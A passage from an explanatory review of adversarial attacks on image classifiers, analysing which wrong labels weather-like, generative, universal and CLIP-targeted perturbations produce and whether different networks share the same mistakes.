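Two later attacks on UCM use perturbations that could be mistaken for weather. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers parts of the picture with clouds made from Perlin noise, a standard computer graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures. Like the one-pixel attack, this attack uses differential evolution and has access only to the network's probabilities. It searches for the cloud shape and thickness that most reduce the probability of the true class, with a penalty for large changes, and stops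 as soon as the label changes. On 400 test pictures, it succeeded about 91% of the time, averaged over eight networks, and needed about 207 queries per success.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, used fog made from the same kind of noise, but adjusted it with the network's gradients. The attack changes the fog in 20 steps of 1/255 each and smooths it slightly after every step. The final image is 60% fog and 40% original. Random fog of the same density left most networks with more than 90% of their normal accuracy.

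Ignoring smoothing, those 20 steps can change a colour value in the final picture by at most 9.6/255, because the fog pattern makes up only 48% of the blend (the rest of the fog is a constant white). The part of the fog adjusted to fool the network is therefore about as large as an ordinary PGD perturbation. The attack succeeded 96.8% of the time on UCM, again averaged over eight networks.

Both papers print a confusion matrix for each network, and five architectures appear in both: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet101, DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. The next table compares their results and includes the earlier satellite and radar results.

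| Study | Perturbation | Networks | Labels that attracted many errors | Mistakes that recurred across networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | small changes to all pixels | 2 | beach | none named |
| Peng and colleagues | one to three radar reflectors | 8 | none named | D7→ZIL131, ZSU234 or T62 |
| Ma and colleagues | clouds | 8 | intersection (VGG16), sparse residential (DenseNet121) | baseball diamond→golf course |
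| Zhuang and colleagues | fog | 8 | golf course (ResNet50), river (DenseNet201) | chaparral→forest |

### Pairs that persist and labels that do not

The labels that attract errors from many classes differ between networks under the same attack. Ma and colleagues attribute this to differences in the networks' decision boundaries, and Zhuang and colleagues give a similar explanation. For ResNet50, the most common wrong label also appears to have differed between studies. ResNet50 accounted for 2,899 of the 2,912 successful attacks on UCM in 2019, when most wrong labels were "beach", but under fog its most common wrong label was "golf course". The attack and the training run both changed between those studies, so either could explain the difference.

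The attack can concentrate a classifier's predictions in a few classes. In *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022), a single perturbation made VGG19 assign over 88% of the validation images to three of the 38 classes.

Because the fog attack is strong, the network may also have more influence over the label. When Zhuang and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong class on UCM, they reached it 97.7% of the time on average. The attack could therefore probably move most pictures into most wrong classes, and an untargeted attack could end in any of several. The cloud attack stops at the first change of label, so it is a somewhat better guide to the nearest class, although its random search may cross a more distant boundary first.

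The chaparral→forest pair appeared in all eight networks despite this freedom. Chaparral is dense scrub that looks much like woodland from above. A general bias towards "forest" probably doesn't explain the pair, since at least two of the networks predicted other labels more often. The baseball diamond→golf course pair also appeared in VGG16 and DenseNet121, although under clouds they most often predicted "intersection" and "sparse residential", respectively.

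Chance does not plausibly explain either pair. If each network's most common wrong label for chaparral were picked at random from the 20 wrong labels, all eight networks would almost never agree, even though each was tested on at most 20 chaparral pictures. But the networks in each study were trained on the same pictures and started from pretrained weights, so the agreement could come from what they had learned as well as from how the scenes look.

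The networks also seem able to make the same mistake when their internal features change in different ways. Zhuang and colleagues made fog images using three networks together, then measured how similarly the fog shifted the features of those networks and five others, on a scale from 0 to 1. On UCM, the average score was 0.61 for ResNet101 and 0.05 for VGG16, yet both mistook chaparral for forest. The comparison is loose because the confusion matrices, which show these mistakes, seem to come from fog made separately for each network.

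Persistence across networks is also different from persistence across attacks. Ma and colleagues single out baseball diamonds misclassified as golf courses, Zhuang and colleagues single out chaparral misclassified as forest, and neither paper discusses the other's pair. Neither reports whether golf courses were also misclassified as baseball diamonds, or forest as chaparral.

Clouds and fog might create some of these pairs by hiding detail. A baseball diamond with its infield under cloud looks mostly like grass, and so does a golf course. Zhuang and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lost in random fog, but they do not report which wrong labels the networks gave. If networks also labeled chaparral as forest in random fog, lost detail would explain that pair better than the attack's search for a nearby boundary.

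Mistakes on unaltered pictures would be another useful baseline, but UCM is too small to provide one. Zhuang and colleagues' networks misclassified between 20 and 49 of the 420 test pictures, about one or two per class.

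## Adversarial images made by generative models

The attacks described so far all alter an existing picture. A generative model can instead produce a new picture from random numbers, so there is no original to stay close to and no budget ε. The picture's true class is the one the attacker requested, provided that a person also sees that class in it. Without a budget, the wrong label no longer has to be a nearby class. In one experiment, a classifier mostly labelled generated airplanes as birds and cats, and seldom as ships. Generators also introduce errors, because a badly drawn airplane may actually look like a bird.

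### Searching a generator's inputs

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, attacked a classifier with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector (z), into a picture, while a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. The two train against each other. The generator in this study also takes a class label, such as airplane or frog, which sets the kind of picture it produces. For CIFAR-10, z contains 80 numbers.

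An evolutionary algorithm searches for latent vectors whose pictures fool the classifier, a ResNet56 with an accuracy of 94.4%. It starts with 100 random vectors for the requested class k. The generator draws a picture from each one, the classifier gives its ten probabilities, and a fitness function turns these into a score. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks three vectors at random and takes the best. It then combines two parents by exchanging the stretch of numbers between two cut points, and changes some values at random. The search lasts 400 rounds, and Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran it 30 times per class with each of two fitness functions:

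f₁ = 1 − p₍₁₎

f₂ = [1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎)] + [1 − p_k]

Here p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and p_k is the probability of the requested class. The two functions favour different pictures, as four made-up results for a generated airplane show:

| Airplane | Bird | Cat | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
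| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

f₁ rewards only uncertainty, so a confident mistake scores no better than a confident correct answer. f₂ is highest when two wrong classes tie, which means that the search heads for a boundary between, say, birds and cats rather than for the nearest edge of the airplane region.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh counted every misclassified picture that the generator made during the searches. Their percentages imply 400,000 pictures per class for each function. The classifier mislabelled 58% of all pictures with f₁ and 75% with f₂, and airplanes were the easiest class to attack, at 76% and 90%. Airplanes are also the only CIFAR-10 class for which they give the wrong labels:

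| Label given to generated airplanes | f₁, all errors | f₁, probability above 90% | f₂, all errors | f₂, probability above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 31.8% | 39.6% | 24.8% | 28.8% |
| cat | 30.7% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 31.1% |
| frog | 11.0% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| deer | 8.4% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| ship | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| horse | 4.3% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| truck | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
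| dog | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| car | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

They write that birds and cats made up over 60% of the errors with both functions. But the shares with the two functions are 66% and just under 60% for confident errors, and 62% and 56% for all errors.

These shares are based on hundreds of thousands of pictures, but pictures from the same search descend from the same few vectors, and many must be near-copies. The effective sample is closer to 30 searches per function than to 300,000 separate pictures.

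### Why airplanes became birds and cats

Adversarially trained networks confused altered planes and ships in both directions, but here "ship" is below the 11.1% expected by chance in every column. One reason is surely that the evolutionary search has no perturbation budget. An altered photograph of an airplane keeps its outline and its sky, while the search can move to any picture the generator can draw. The search's results therefore don't measure how far airplane photographs are from other classes.

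The effect may be partly due to f₂ favoring ties between two wrong classes, but that can't be the main cause. Birds and cats are also the most common classes with f₁, which doesn't favor such ties, and 74% of the misclassified airplanes under f₂ had a top probability above 50%, so they were not exact ties.

Oddly, the classifier labeled almost none of these airplanes "dog". Cat and dog are the pair most consistently confused in altered photographs, so if the airplanes resembled cats, the classifier would probably have labeled a fair number of them "dog". "Cat" may instead be a default label for images the network can't identify, as it was for several adversarially trained networks. The wrong labels for the other nine classes would show whether it is.

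Their results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, support the same conclusion. With f₂, the classifier labelled 63,784 generated 3s as 9s, 59% of its errors on 3s, but mislabelled only 1,698 of about 150,000 generated 9s. A network that readily labels strange-looking digits as 9s would explain both numbers. Nesmachnow and Toutouh instead suggest that 9s are hard to attack because they resemble other digits, but resemblance should make confusion easier.

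All of this assumes that the generated airplanes still looked like airplanes. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify every picture correctly, but they describe no test with people, and nobody could have inspected all 5.3 million misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures. Some may not have been recognisable, because mutation can produce inputs unlike those used to train the generator. A vector of 80 random values from a standard normal distribution nearly always has a length close to √80, or 8.9. If mutation adds a second random draw to each value, the length grows to about √160, or 12.6, which would hardly ever occur in training. Neither fitness function penalises such inputs, so a search for pictures that a classifier gets wrong may well find some that people can't classify either.

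Software testers have a better check, which is to ask people what the pictures show. For *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people judged misclassified pictures from several kinds of generator, with two people per picture. For CIFAR-10 they could choose any of the ten classes or "Not a real-world object". *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) used the same design with 220 people. Automatic checks can't replace these human judgments because they test whether a picture resembles the training data in general, not whether it still shows the requested class.

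### Mistakes that come from the generator

Classifiers trained on images from a flawed generator can share misclassified class pairs even without an attack. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained a ResNet50, a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer on synthetic versions of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on 10,000 real photographs. One training set was CIFAKE, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three networks trained on it tended to misclassify frogs as birds and cats.

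When trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, MobileNetV2 had an F1 score of 0.12 for frogs and the vision transformer had 0.49. The F1 score combines the share of frogs that a network identifies with the share of its "frog" labels that are correct. The same designs scored 0.86 and 0.96 when trained on real photographs. Training on synthetic images from another generator, EDM, led to similar but much milder confusions, so the problem was mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of frogs.

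Bennett and Min found the frog→cat confusion in all six of their networks, which were trained on real photographs, so the generator probably increased a confusion that already existed. Frog→cat is therefore less informative than frog→bird, which was not among the pairs their networks shared.

Paxton and colleagues then replaced the synthetic frogs in the training set with real ones, without changing the other training classes, the network designs or the test pictures. Recall for frogs rose by between 0.66 and 0.92, but precision fell by between 0.42 and 0.69. The networks now often labeled other pictures as frogs, whereas before they had often missed the frogs. This is probably because frogs were now the only real photographs in the training set, so looking like a photograph became evidence for "frog".

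The networks in this experiment were trained on synthetic pictures and tested on real ones, the reverse of the evolutionary attack, but the mismatch is of the same kind. A classifier trained on real airplanes may mislabel a GAN's airplanes even when nobody searches for pictures that cause errors. Nesmachnow and Toutouh could measure this by classifying random pictures from their generator, but they report results only for searches. Even a simpler local search with f₂ produced errors on 55% of the pictures, compared with 75% for their evolutionary search.

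### A diffusion model trained on attacked digits

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, did include such a control. They worked with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, it receives a mixture of a picture x₀ and random noise n,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n

where a_t sets how much of the picture survives at step t. From x_t, t and the class label, the model learns to predict n. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

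When Beerens and colleagues trained this model on ordinary MNIST digits, their classifier gave 99.5% of the model's images the intended label. The generator alone therefore caused almost no errors.

They then attacked the 60,000 training digits with untargeted PGD. They limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. The attack succeeded on 51,918 digits. They trained a new diffusion model on only these adversarial images and their true labels, without the classifier's wrong labels. The model generated 100 images of each digit from 0 to 9, and the classifier mislabelled 93.6% of them.

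The wrong labels were largely those of the original attack. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues computed the correlation between the row of the PGD confusion matrix and the row for the generated pictures:

| Digits | Correlation of the two rows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 4, 7, 8 and 9 | 0.96 each |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 |

A correlation over ten cells depends mostly on the largest ones, so it can be high even when the proportions differ a lot. For example, if PGD images of one digit are misclassified into five classes in shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5%, and generated images into the same classes in shares of 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5%, the correlation is still 0.86. The values for 2, 3 and 6 are therefore compatible with substantial differences, while values of 0.96 and above mean that the main wrong labels were nearly the same.

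The generative model was not given the wrong labels, so it must have learned them from the attacked images. PGD perturbs each digit separately, but the changes that make this classifier label a 3 as an 8 must be similar enough across 3s for another network to learn and reproduce them in new 3s.

The matching proportions are less surprising. A diffusion model learns to produce each kind of picture about as often as it appears in the training set, so if many attacked 3s contain a pattern that the classifier classifies as "8", many generated 3s will too. The generated pictures therefore replicate the PGD results and are not independent evidence for the same pairs. Beerens and colleagues also used only one classifier and leave tests on others to future work.

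How often generated 9s fool a classifier depends greatly on the method and the classifier. The evolutionary search fooled its classifier with about 1% of the 9s it generated, whereas the classifier of Beerens and colleagues mislabelled all 100 of the 9s they generated.

In further runs, they replaced only part of the training set with attacked digits. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that the generator produces attacked and ordinary digits in the same proportions as its training set, with error rates of 93.6% and 0.5% respectively.

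| Attacked digits in training | Generated digits misclassified | Expected from a simple mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 93.6% | |

The observed rates are only two to three points lower. The generator apparently made some digits with the adversarial pattern and some without, rather than giving all of them a weak version. So someone who slipped attacked pictures into a company's training data could make its generator produce misclassified pictures at nearly the same rate. It is less certain whether the class pairs persist at 20%, because Beerens and colleagues computed correlations only for the fully attacked set.

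### Targets chosen by similarity

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards pictures that show one ImageNet class but contain elements of another. The attacker can have a computer choose the second class by its similarity to the first. To make a classifier label a tiger "toilet paper", the method combines the prompts "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger" at every generation step, and a weight μ sets the share of the second prompt. In the later steps, it also uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the target class.

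The target can be random or the most similar class. To find the most similar one, Collins and colleagues use CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It turns each class name into a list of numbers c, and the target for a picture of class y is

target = the class k ≠ y with the largest (c_y · c_k) / (‖c_y‖ ‖c_k‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The target depends only on the class names, so all tiger images get the same target before the classifier processes any of them. If the first attempt fails, the method tries again with a stronger push, up to five attempts in total. A confusion matrix of the successful attempts would be full of pairs of similar classes, but those pairs would result from the rule for choosing targets and reveal little about the classifier's boundaries.

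The rule can also create one-way pairs. Suppose the similarity is 0.90 between wolf and husky, 0.95 between husky and malamute, and 0.80 between wolf and malamute. The target class for wolf images is then "husky", but the target for husky images is "malamute". The matrix would show wolf→husky and never husky→wolf, even if the classifier confused the two equally in both directions.

Comparing similar targets with random ones is more informative. The next table gives the share of pictures each network misclassified, counting any wrong label.

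| Pictures made against | That network, random target | That network, similar target | Eight other networks, random target | Eight other networks, similar target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 99.3% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 97.9% | 99.4% | 49.8% | 63.4% |
| ViT-H | 98.5% | 99.6% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Pictures with either kind of target almost always fooled the network under attack. Pictures with similar targets fooled the other networks more often than pictures with random targets in two of the three cases. The exception was the vision transformer ViT-H, where Collins and colleagues think visible flaws in the pictures with random targets artificially raised the error rate. The first two rows suggest that mixtures of related classes are hard for many networks, though some of those mixtures may be hard for people too.

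Collins and colleagues saw this problem when they raised μ. For random targets and pictures made against ResNet-50, the average error rate over all nine networks rose from 52.1% at μ = 0 to 69.5% at μ = 0.5. But at high values of μ, some pictures contained both objects, and others showed only the target class. Part of the increase therefore came from pictures that the networks had labelled correctly.

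They settled on μ = 0.2 and showed 60 of the resulting images to 22 people, who reported the true class 91% of the time, the target class 7% and neither 2%. This is much better evidence that the images are recognizable than an unsupported assurance, but it covers only 148 ImageNet classes that Collins and colleagues had picked as easy to recognize. People may do worse on mixtures of similar dog breeds, which the similarity rule tends to pair.

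## One perturbation for every image

Nearly all the attacks described so far fit the change to each picture or generate a new picture for each attempt. A universal perturbation is a pattern that an attacker computes once and can then add to any picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one such pattern can change a network's label for most of the pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Networks assign the altered pictures, whatever they show, to the same few classes, whereas the earlier attacks mainly made networks confuse similar classes.

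### How the pattern is built up

The attacker looks for a perturbation v that stays within a size limit ξ and changes the label of at least a chosen share of pictures, 1 − δ:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( label(x + v) ≠ label(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of pictures one by one. If v already changes the label of a picture x, the algorithm skips it. If not, DeepFool looks for the smallest extra change that carries x + v across a decision boundary. The algorithm adds this change to v, scales or clips v back to the limit if necessary, and keeps going through the set until v fools enough pictures.

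Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training pictures and let each colour value change by up to 10/255. The resulting patterns changed the labels that six networks gave to 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation pictures, depending on the network.

One perturbation can fool many images because the decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations. In the network CaffeNet, most of the shortest paths from images to the boundary lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) links such shared directions to particular classes. Moving an image further along one of them steadily raises or lowers the network's confidence in one class.

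### The graph of dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's classes to see how the perturbation changed the pictures' labels. An arrow runs from one class to another if the perturbation made GoogLeNet classify most pictures of the first class as the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster pointed to the same class, which the researchers called a dominant label. The algorithm found these dominant labels without being instructed to prefer one label over another.

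The clusters are weak evidence. Only one label can receive the majority of a class's pictures, so each class has at most one outgoing arrow, and any cluster in such a graph must have a single end point or a single loop. Two classes would form a loop, for example, if most cat pictures were classified as dogs and most dog pictures as cats. Stronger evidence is that most arrows pointed directly to the dominant label. The drawing leaves out classes with no arrows, so it does not show how many classes had their pictures scattered over several labels.

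### Why one direction fills a column

A linear classifier shows why a shared perturbation favours a few labels. Adding v to a picture x changes the logit of class k to

z_k(x + v) = z_k(x) + w_k · v

The added term does not depend on the picture. The perturbation therefore raises the dog logit by the same amount for a cat, a ship or a dog. To turn cats into dogs, it must raise the dog logit more than the cat logit, which moves real dogs further from the cat boundary. The toy classifier from the first section, with weights (2, 1) for cat and (1, 2) for dog, gives these results:

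| Input | Perturbation | Cat logit | Dog logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (1.5, 1) | none | 4 | 3.5 | cat |
| cat (1.5, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 4 | 4.1 | dog |
| dog (1, 1.5) | none | 3.5 | 4 | dog |
| dog (1, 1.5) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 3.5 | 4.6 | dog |
| dog (1, 1.5) | (0.4, −0.2) | 4.1 | 4 | cat |

An attack that treats each image separately can use one perturbation to make a cat look like a dog to the classifier and another to make a dog look like a cat. A universal attack must use the same perturbation for both images, so it cannot cause both errors in a linear classifier. In a deep network, the perturbation's effect varies from image to image, so some confusion in both directions can remain.

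The two patterns are easy to tell apart in a confusion matrix. In the made-up example below, with 100 pictures per class, the first number in each cell is for separate attacks and the second is for one shared perturbation.

| True class | cat | dog | airplane | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 30 / 8 | 60 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 87 |
| dog | 60 / 2 | 30 / 8 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 87 |
| airplane | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 40 / 30 | 50 / 68 |
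| ship | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 50 / 1 | 40 / 99 |

When each image is attacked separately, pairs of classes are mistaken for each other in both directions, similar to the averaged confusion matrix in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. The shared perturbation instead causes images of other classes to be classified as "ship", while ships keep their label.

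Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that inputs from the dominant class also resisted perturbation in a network that recognises spoken commands. Their perturbations changed the labels of about 38% of the recordings on average, but of almost none from the dominant class. They too built each perturbation from DeepFool steps, each of which moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary. The dominant labels therefore seem to result from combining the steps into one vector, rather than from a bias towards those labels in the individual steps.

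### How many pictures one label attracts

Later attacks gave an even larger share of pictures the same label. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, searched for a perturbation whose logits barely change when a picture is added to it. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, instead pushed each picture's features in the layer just before the logits away from their original direction. Neither method has a target class. The table gives the most common label for perturbed ImageNet pictures and the share of pictures that received it. For the 2021 attack, it also gives results for a perturbation computed on COCO, a different collection of photographs.

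| Network | 2021 attack, ImageNet | 2021 attack, COCO | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | sock, 84.1% | church, 85.2% | brain coral, 93.3% |
| VGG19 | common iguana, 92.9% | common iguana, 87.9% | brain coral, 93.5% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain, 84.4% | theater curtain, 84.3% | theater curtain, 86.4% |
| DenseNet121 | carton, 77.5% | theater curtain, 74.3% | |

If predictions were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, each label would get 0.1% of them. Both papers took their trained networks from the same public library, so the attack probably caused VGG19's switch from "common iguana" to "brain coral". The dominant label also changed for VGG16 and DenseNet121 when only the pictures used to compute the perturbation changed. "Theater curtain" on ResNet152 is the only label here that stayed dominant both when the attack changed and when the pictures changed.

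Strong attacks don't always push images into a single class. The 2022 attack changed AlexNet's label for 97.8% of images, but only 35% of them got the most common label, and 61% got one of the top five. On ResNet50, 51% got the top label and 83% got one of the top three. On three vision transformers, the top label's share ranged from 64% to 79%.

In the satellite case of attack selectivity mentioned earlier, VGG19 assigned over 88% of pictures to three of 38 classes, which fits this range. An even spread would put about 8% in those three classes. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* trained a second network to turn random noise into the perturbation, again with a limit of 10/255, and found similar concentrations on three other networks.

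### Large regions or strong patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so a perturbation is likely to push an image into one of them. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) tested this on VGG16, using a perturbation that made the network label 90.1% of pictures "brain coral". If that class filled most of the space around ordinary pictures, random noise should often lead there too. Random noise changed the label of 42.7% of pictures, but the network labelled only 50 of 50,000 "brain coral", the same as the number of real brain coral pictures in the set.

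Perturbations computed from images of a single class also worked almost as well on all classes, but the dominant label changed with the class used. If a label dominated because its region was large, the same label should have dominated in every case.

Vadillo and colleagues gave their speech network a million random sounds. It classified all of them as "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is a weaker test, because random sound is unlike speech and may lie far from any real recording. Even the noise test on pictures doesn't rule out one version of the idea, because noise moves a picture a little in every direction and would miss a region that is close in only a few directions.

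Better evidence suggests that the perturbation itself acts like a strong example of the dominant class. When Zhang and colleagues fed VGG16 the perturbation without any picture, its highest logits nearly matched the average for perturbed pictures. With the 2022 attack, all nine networks tested gave the perturbation alone the same label they most often gave perturbed pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) describes the pictures as acting like noise added to the perturbation, but reports that perturbations made for a single picture behaved like noise themselves.

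Zhang and colleagues compared a network's internal features for a perturbed picture with its features for the original picture and for the perturbation. The perturbed picture's features were closer to the original's in the first few layers, but much closer to the perturbation's in the deeper layers. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that universal perturbations increased the certainty of networks' predictions in earlier layers.

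This explains how a label can dominate, but not which label will. Vadillo and colleagues searched for small perturbations that their network confidently assigned to a chosen class, making 100 attempts for each of the 12 classes. The perturbations for "left" and "unknown", the usual dominant classes, changed the labels of 32.6% and 30.3% of recordings, while those for the other classes changed 16.9% to 25.5%. They conclude that a network is more sensitive to the patterns of some classes than others, and that an untargeted search ends up finding those patterns.

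With "left" excluded as a target, "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs, and when both were excluded, "up" dominated in seven. Attacks on image networks can also push pictures into many different classes. In targeted tests on VGG16, the 2022 attack moved 93.7% of pictures into "brain coral" and between 73% and 84% into each of ten classes picked at random. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) reports success rates above 80% for every CIFAR-10 class. A dominant label is therefore the one that a given search reaches most easily out of many possible labels, and its lead can be small enough that a different attack or set of pictures makes another label dominant.

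### One perturbation against CLIP

The most extreme CIFAR-10 result comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), who attacked CLIP models in *X-Transfer Attacks*. Like the CLIP model that NatADiff used to compare class names, these models turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To label a picture, they choose the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's, such as "an image of a ship".

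Huang and colleagues computed one perturbation δ with a limit of 12/255, using ImageNet pictures and a pool of up to 64 CLIP image encoders. They minimised the average similarity between a picture's embeddings before and after the change:

minimise the average of cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over pictures x and selected encoders f

With the full pool, each step used 16 encoders, chosen to favour those that the perturbation had fooled least and those the search had seldom tried. The formula contains no class names, so it can't favour a runner-up as some of the earlier loss functions do. They tested the results on nine encoders outside the pool, and list the most common labels for one of them, OpenAI's ViT-L/14:

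| Pictures | Most common labels under attack |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ship 87.6%, airplane 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ray 99.2% |
| traffic signs | snowflake warning 76.0%, stop 4.3% |
| scenes (SUN397) | cheese factory 30.7%, trench 10.7% |
| ImageNet | jay 18.0%, dust jacket 3.4% |
| food | cheese plate 16.7%, grilled cheese sandwich 14.6% |
| car models | Bentley Arnage 9.8%, Honda Odyssey 8.0% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, 87.6% means 8,760 "ship" labels. At most 1,000 of these can be correct, so the encoder mislabeled at least 7,760 of the 9,000 other pictures as ships. Only 380 pictures were assigned to the eight classes other than ship and airplane. Cat→dog and dog→cat errors therefore total at most 380, and fewer if any animals, automobiles or trucks kept their correct label.

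The test set contains 1,000 airplanes, so most of the 860 "airplane" labels could belong to airplanes that were still classified correctly after the perturbation. The percentages therefore show only one full column, and they do not establish a special link between ships and airplanes.

Concentration varies greatly between collections, although the encoder is the same. Part of the reason may be picture size. CLIP enlarges the small CIFAR pictures to 224×224 pixels, so they have little fine detail to compete with the perturbation. STL-10 has nearly the same classes but larger pictures, and there the attack reduced accuracy by 57.1%, averaged over the nine encoders, compared with 87.6% on CIFAR-10. (That this second figure equals the share of ships is a coincidence.)

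Huang and colleagues trace the perturbations to the encoders' training data. Many of the patterns look like buildings to a person. When the researchers repeated the attack with four encoders trained further on satellite pictures, the patterns looked like satellite imagery, whether they were computed on ImageNet or on satellite pictures. The researchers suspect that building-like patterns are especially disruptive for encoders trained on pictures from the web, but those encoders' training sets are too large and poorly documented for them to check.

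This may explain what the patterns look like, but not why the encoder outputs "ship". Huang and colleagues note that the labels have no obvious connection to buildings, and suggest that a cheese-like texture might link the snowflake sign to the cheese labels. Classifying the perturbation alone, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show whether the encoder labels it "ship" even without an image. Labels from the other eight encoders would show whether only this one outputs "ship".

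### Where the original class still matters

Even strong universal perturbations fail on some images, and different perturbations mostly fail on the same ones. Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG16, each of which left the labels of roughly 1,300 to 1,440 of the 50,000 images unchanged. Any two perturbations had more than 1,000 of these images in common, compared with fewer than 50 expected by chance. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges and repetitive patterns, which may compete with the perturbation.

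Similarity between classes can still affect which labels the perturbed images receive. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Radji, 2022) repeated the original experiment with a smaller network, VGG-11, on VOC2012, a dataset with 20 classes such as cat, dog, bus and sofa. A perturbation computed from 1,000 images changed 56% of the labels. The graph of these changes contained dominant labels, but it also had strong links between classes from the same broad category, such as cat and dog. A layout program that was not given the categories placed related classes together.

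Radji reads these groups from the drawing and gives no counts for individual pairs. VOC2012 pictures can also show several objects, but he scored only one true label for each. If a picture shows a person with a dog, a switch from "person" to "dog" is hardly a mistake. This would mostly link things that appear together, though, and seems less likely to explain all the links within a category.

The linear formula shows how both patterns can occur at once. Suppose that for a cat picture, the dog logit is 0.5 below the cat logit and the ship logit is 8 below it. A perturbation that raises "dog" by 0.6 and "ship" by 3, relative to "cat", changes the classification to "dog", because "ship" is still 5 below "cat". At four times the strength, the increases are 2.4 and 12, which put "dog" 1.9 above "cat" and "ship" 4 above it. A weak universal perturbation can therefore cause cats to be classified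 as a neighbouring class, while a stronger one in the same direction causes them to be given the dominant label.

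## Whether two networks make the same mistake

Two networks can have identical confusion matrices and still never give the same wrong label to the same picture. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures of cats, and two networks each label 50 of them as dogs and 50 as frogs. The networks may agree on every picture, or one may label as dogs all the pictures that the other labels as frogs. To distinguish these cases, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues made adversarial images against one network and recorded how a second network labeled them, in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). When an image fooled both networks, the two wrong labels usually matched, but even near-identical networks sometimes gave different ones. The leading explanation for the matches is that networks trained on the same data learn the same fragile patterns. Several experiments support this explanation,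 but they do not show why those patterns make a cat look like a dog rather than a ship.

### Three outcomes for one image

Waseda and colleagues start with pictures that both networks classify correctly, and keep only the altered images that fool the source network, the one under attack. Suppose the source classifies an altered cat as a dog. The second network is unfooled if it still answers "cat". It makes the same mistake if it answers "dog", and a different mistake if it gives any other wrong answer, such as "frog". With y for the true class, y₁ for the source's wrong label and F₂(x′) for the second network's answer, the three ratios are

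unfooled: P( F₂(x′) = y )

same mistake: P( F₂(x′) = y₁ )

different mistake: P( F₂(x′) is neither y nor y₁ )

They add up to 1, and the two kinds of mistake together make up the fooled ratio, the usual measure of transfer.

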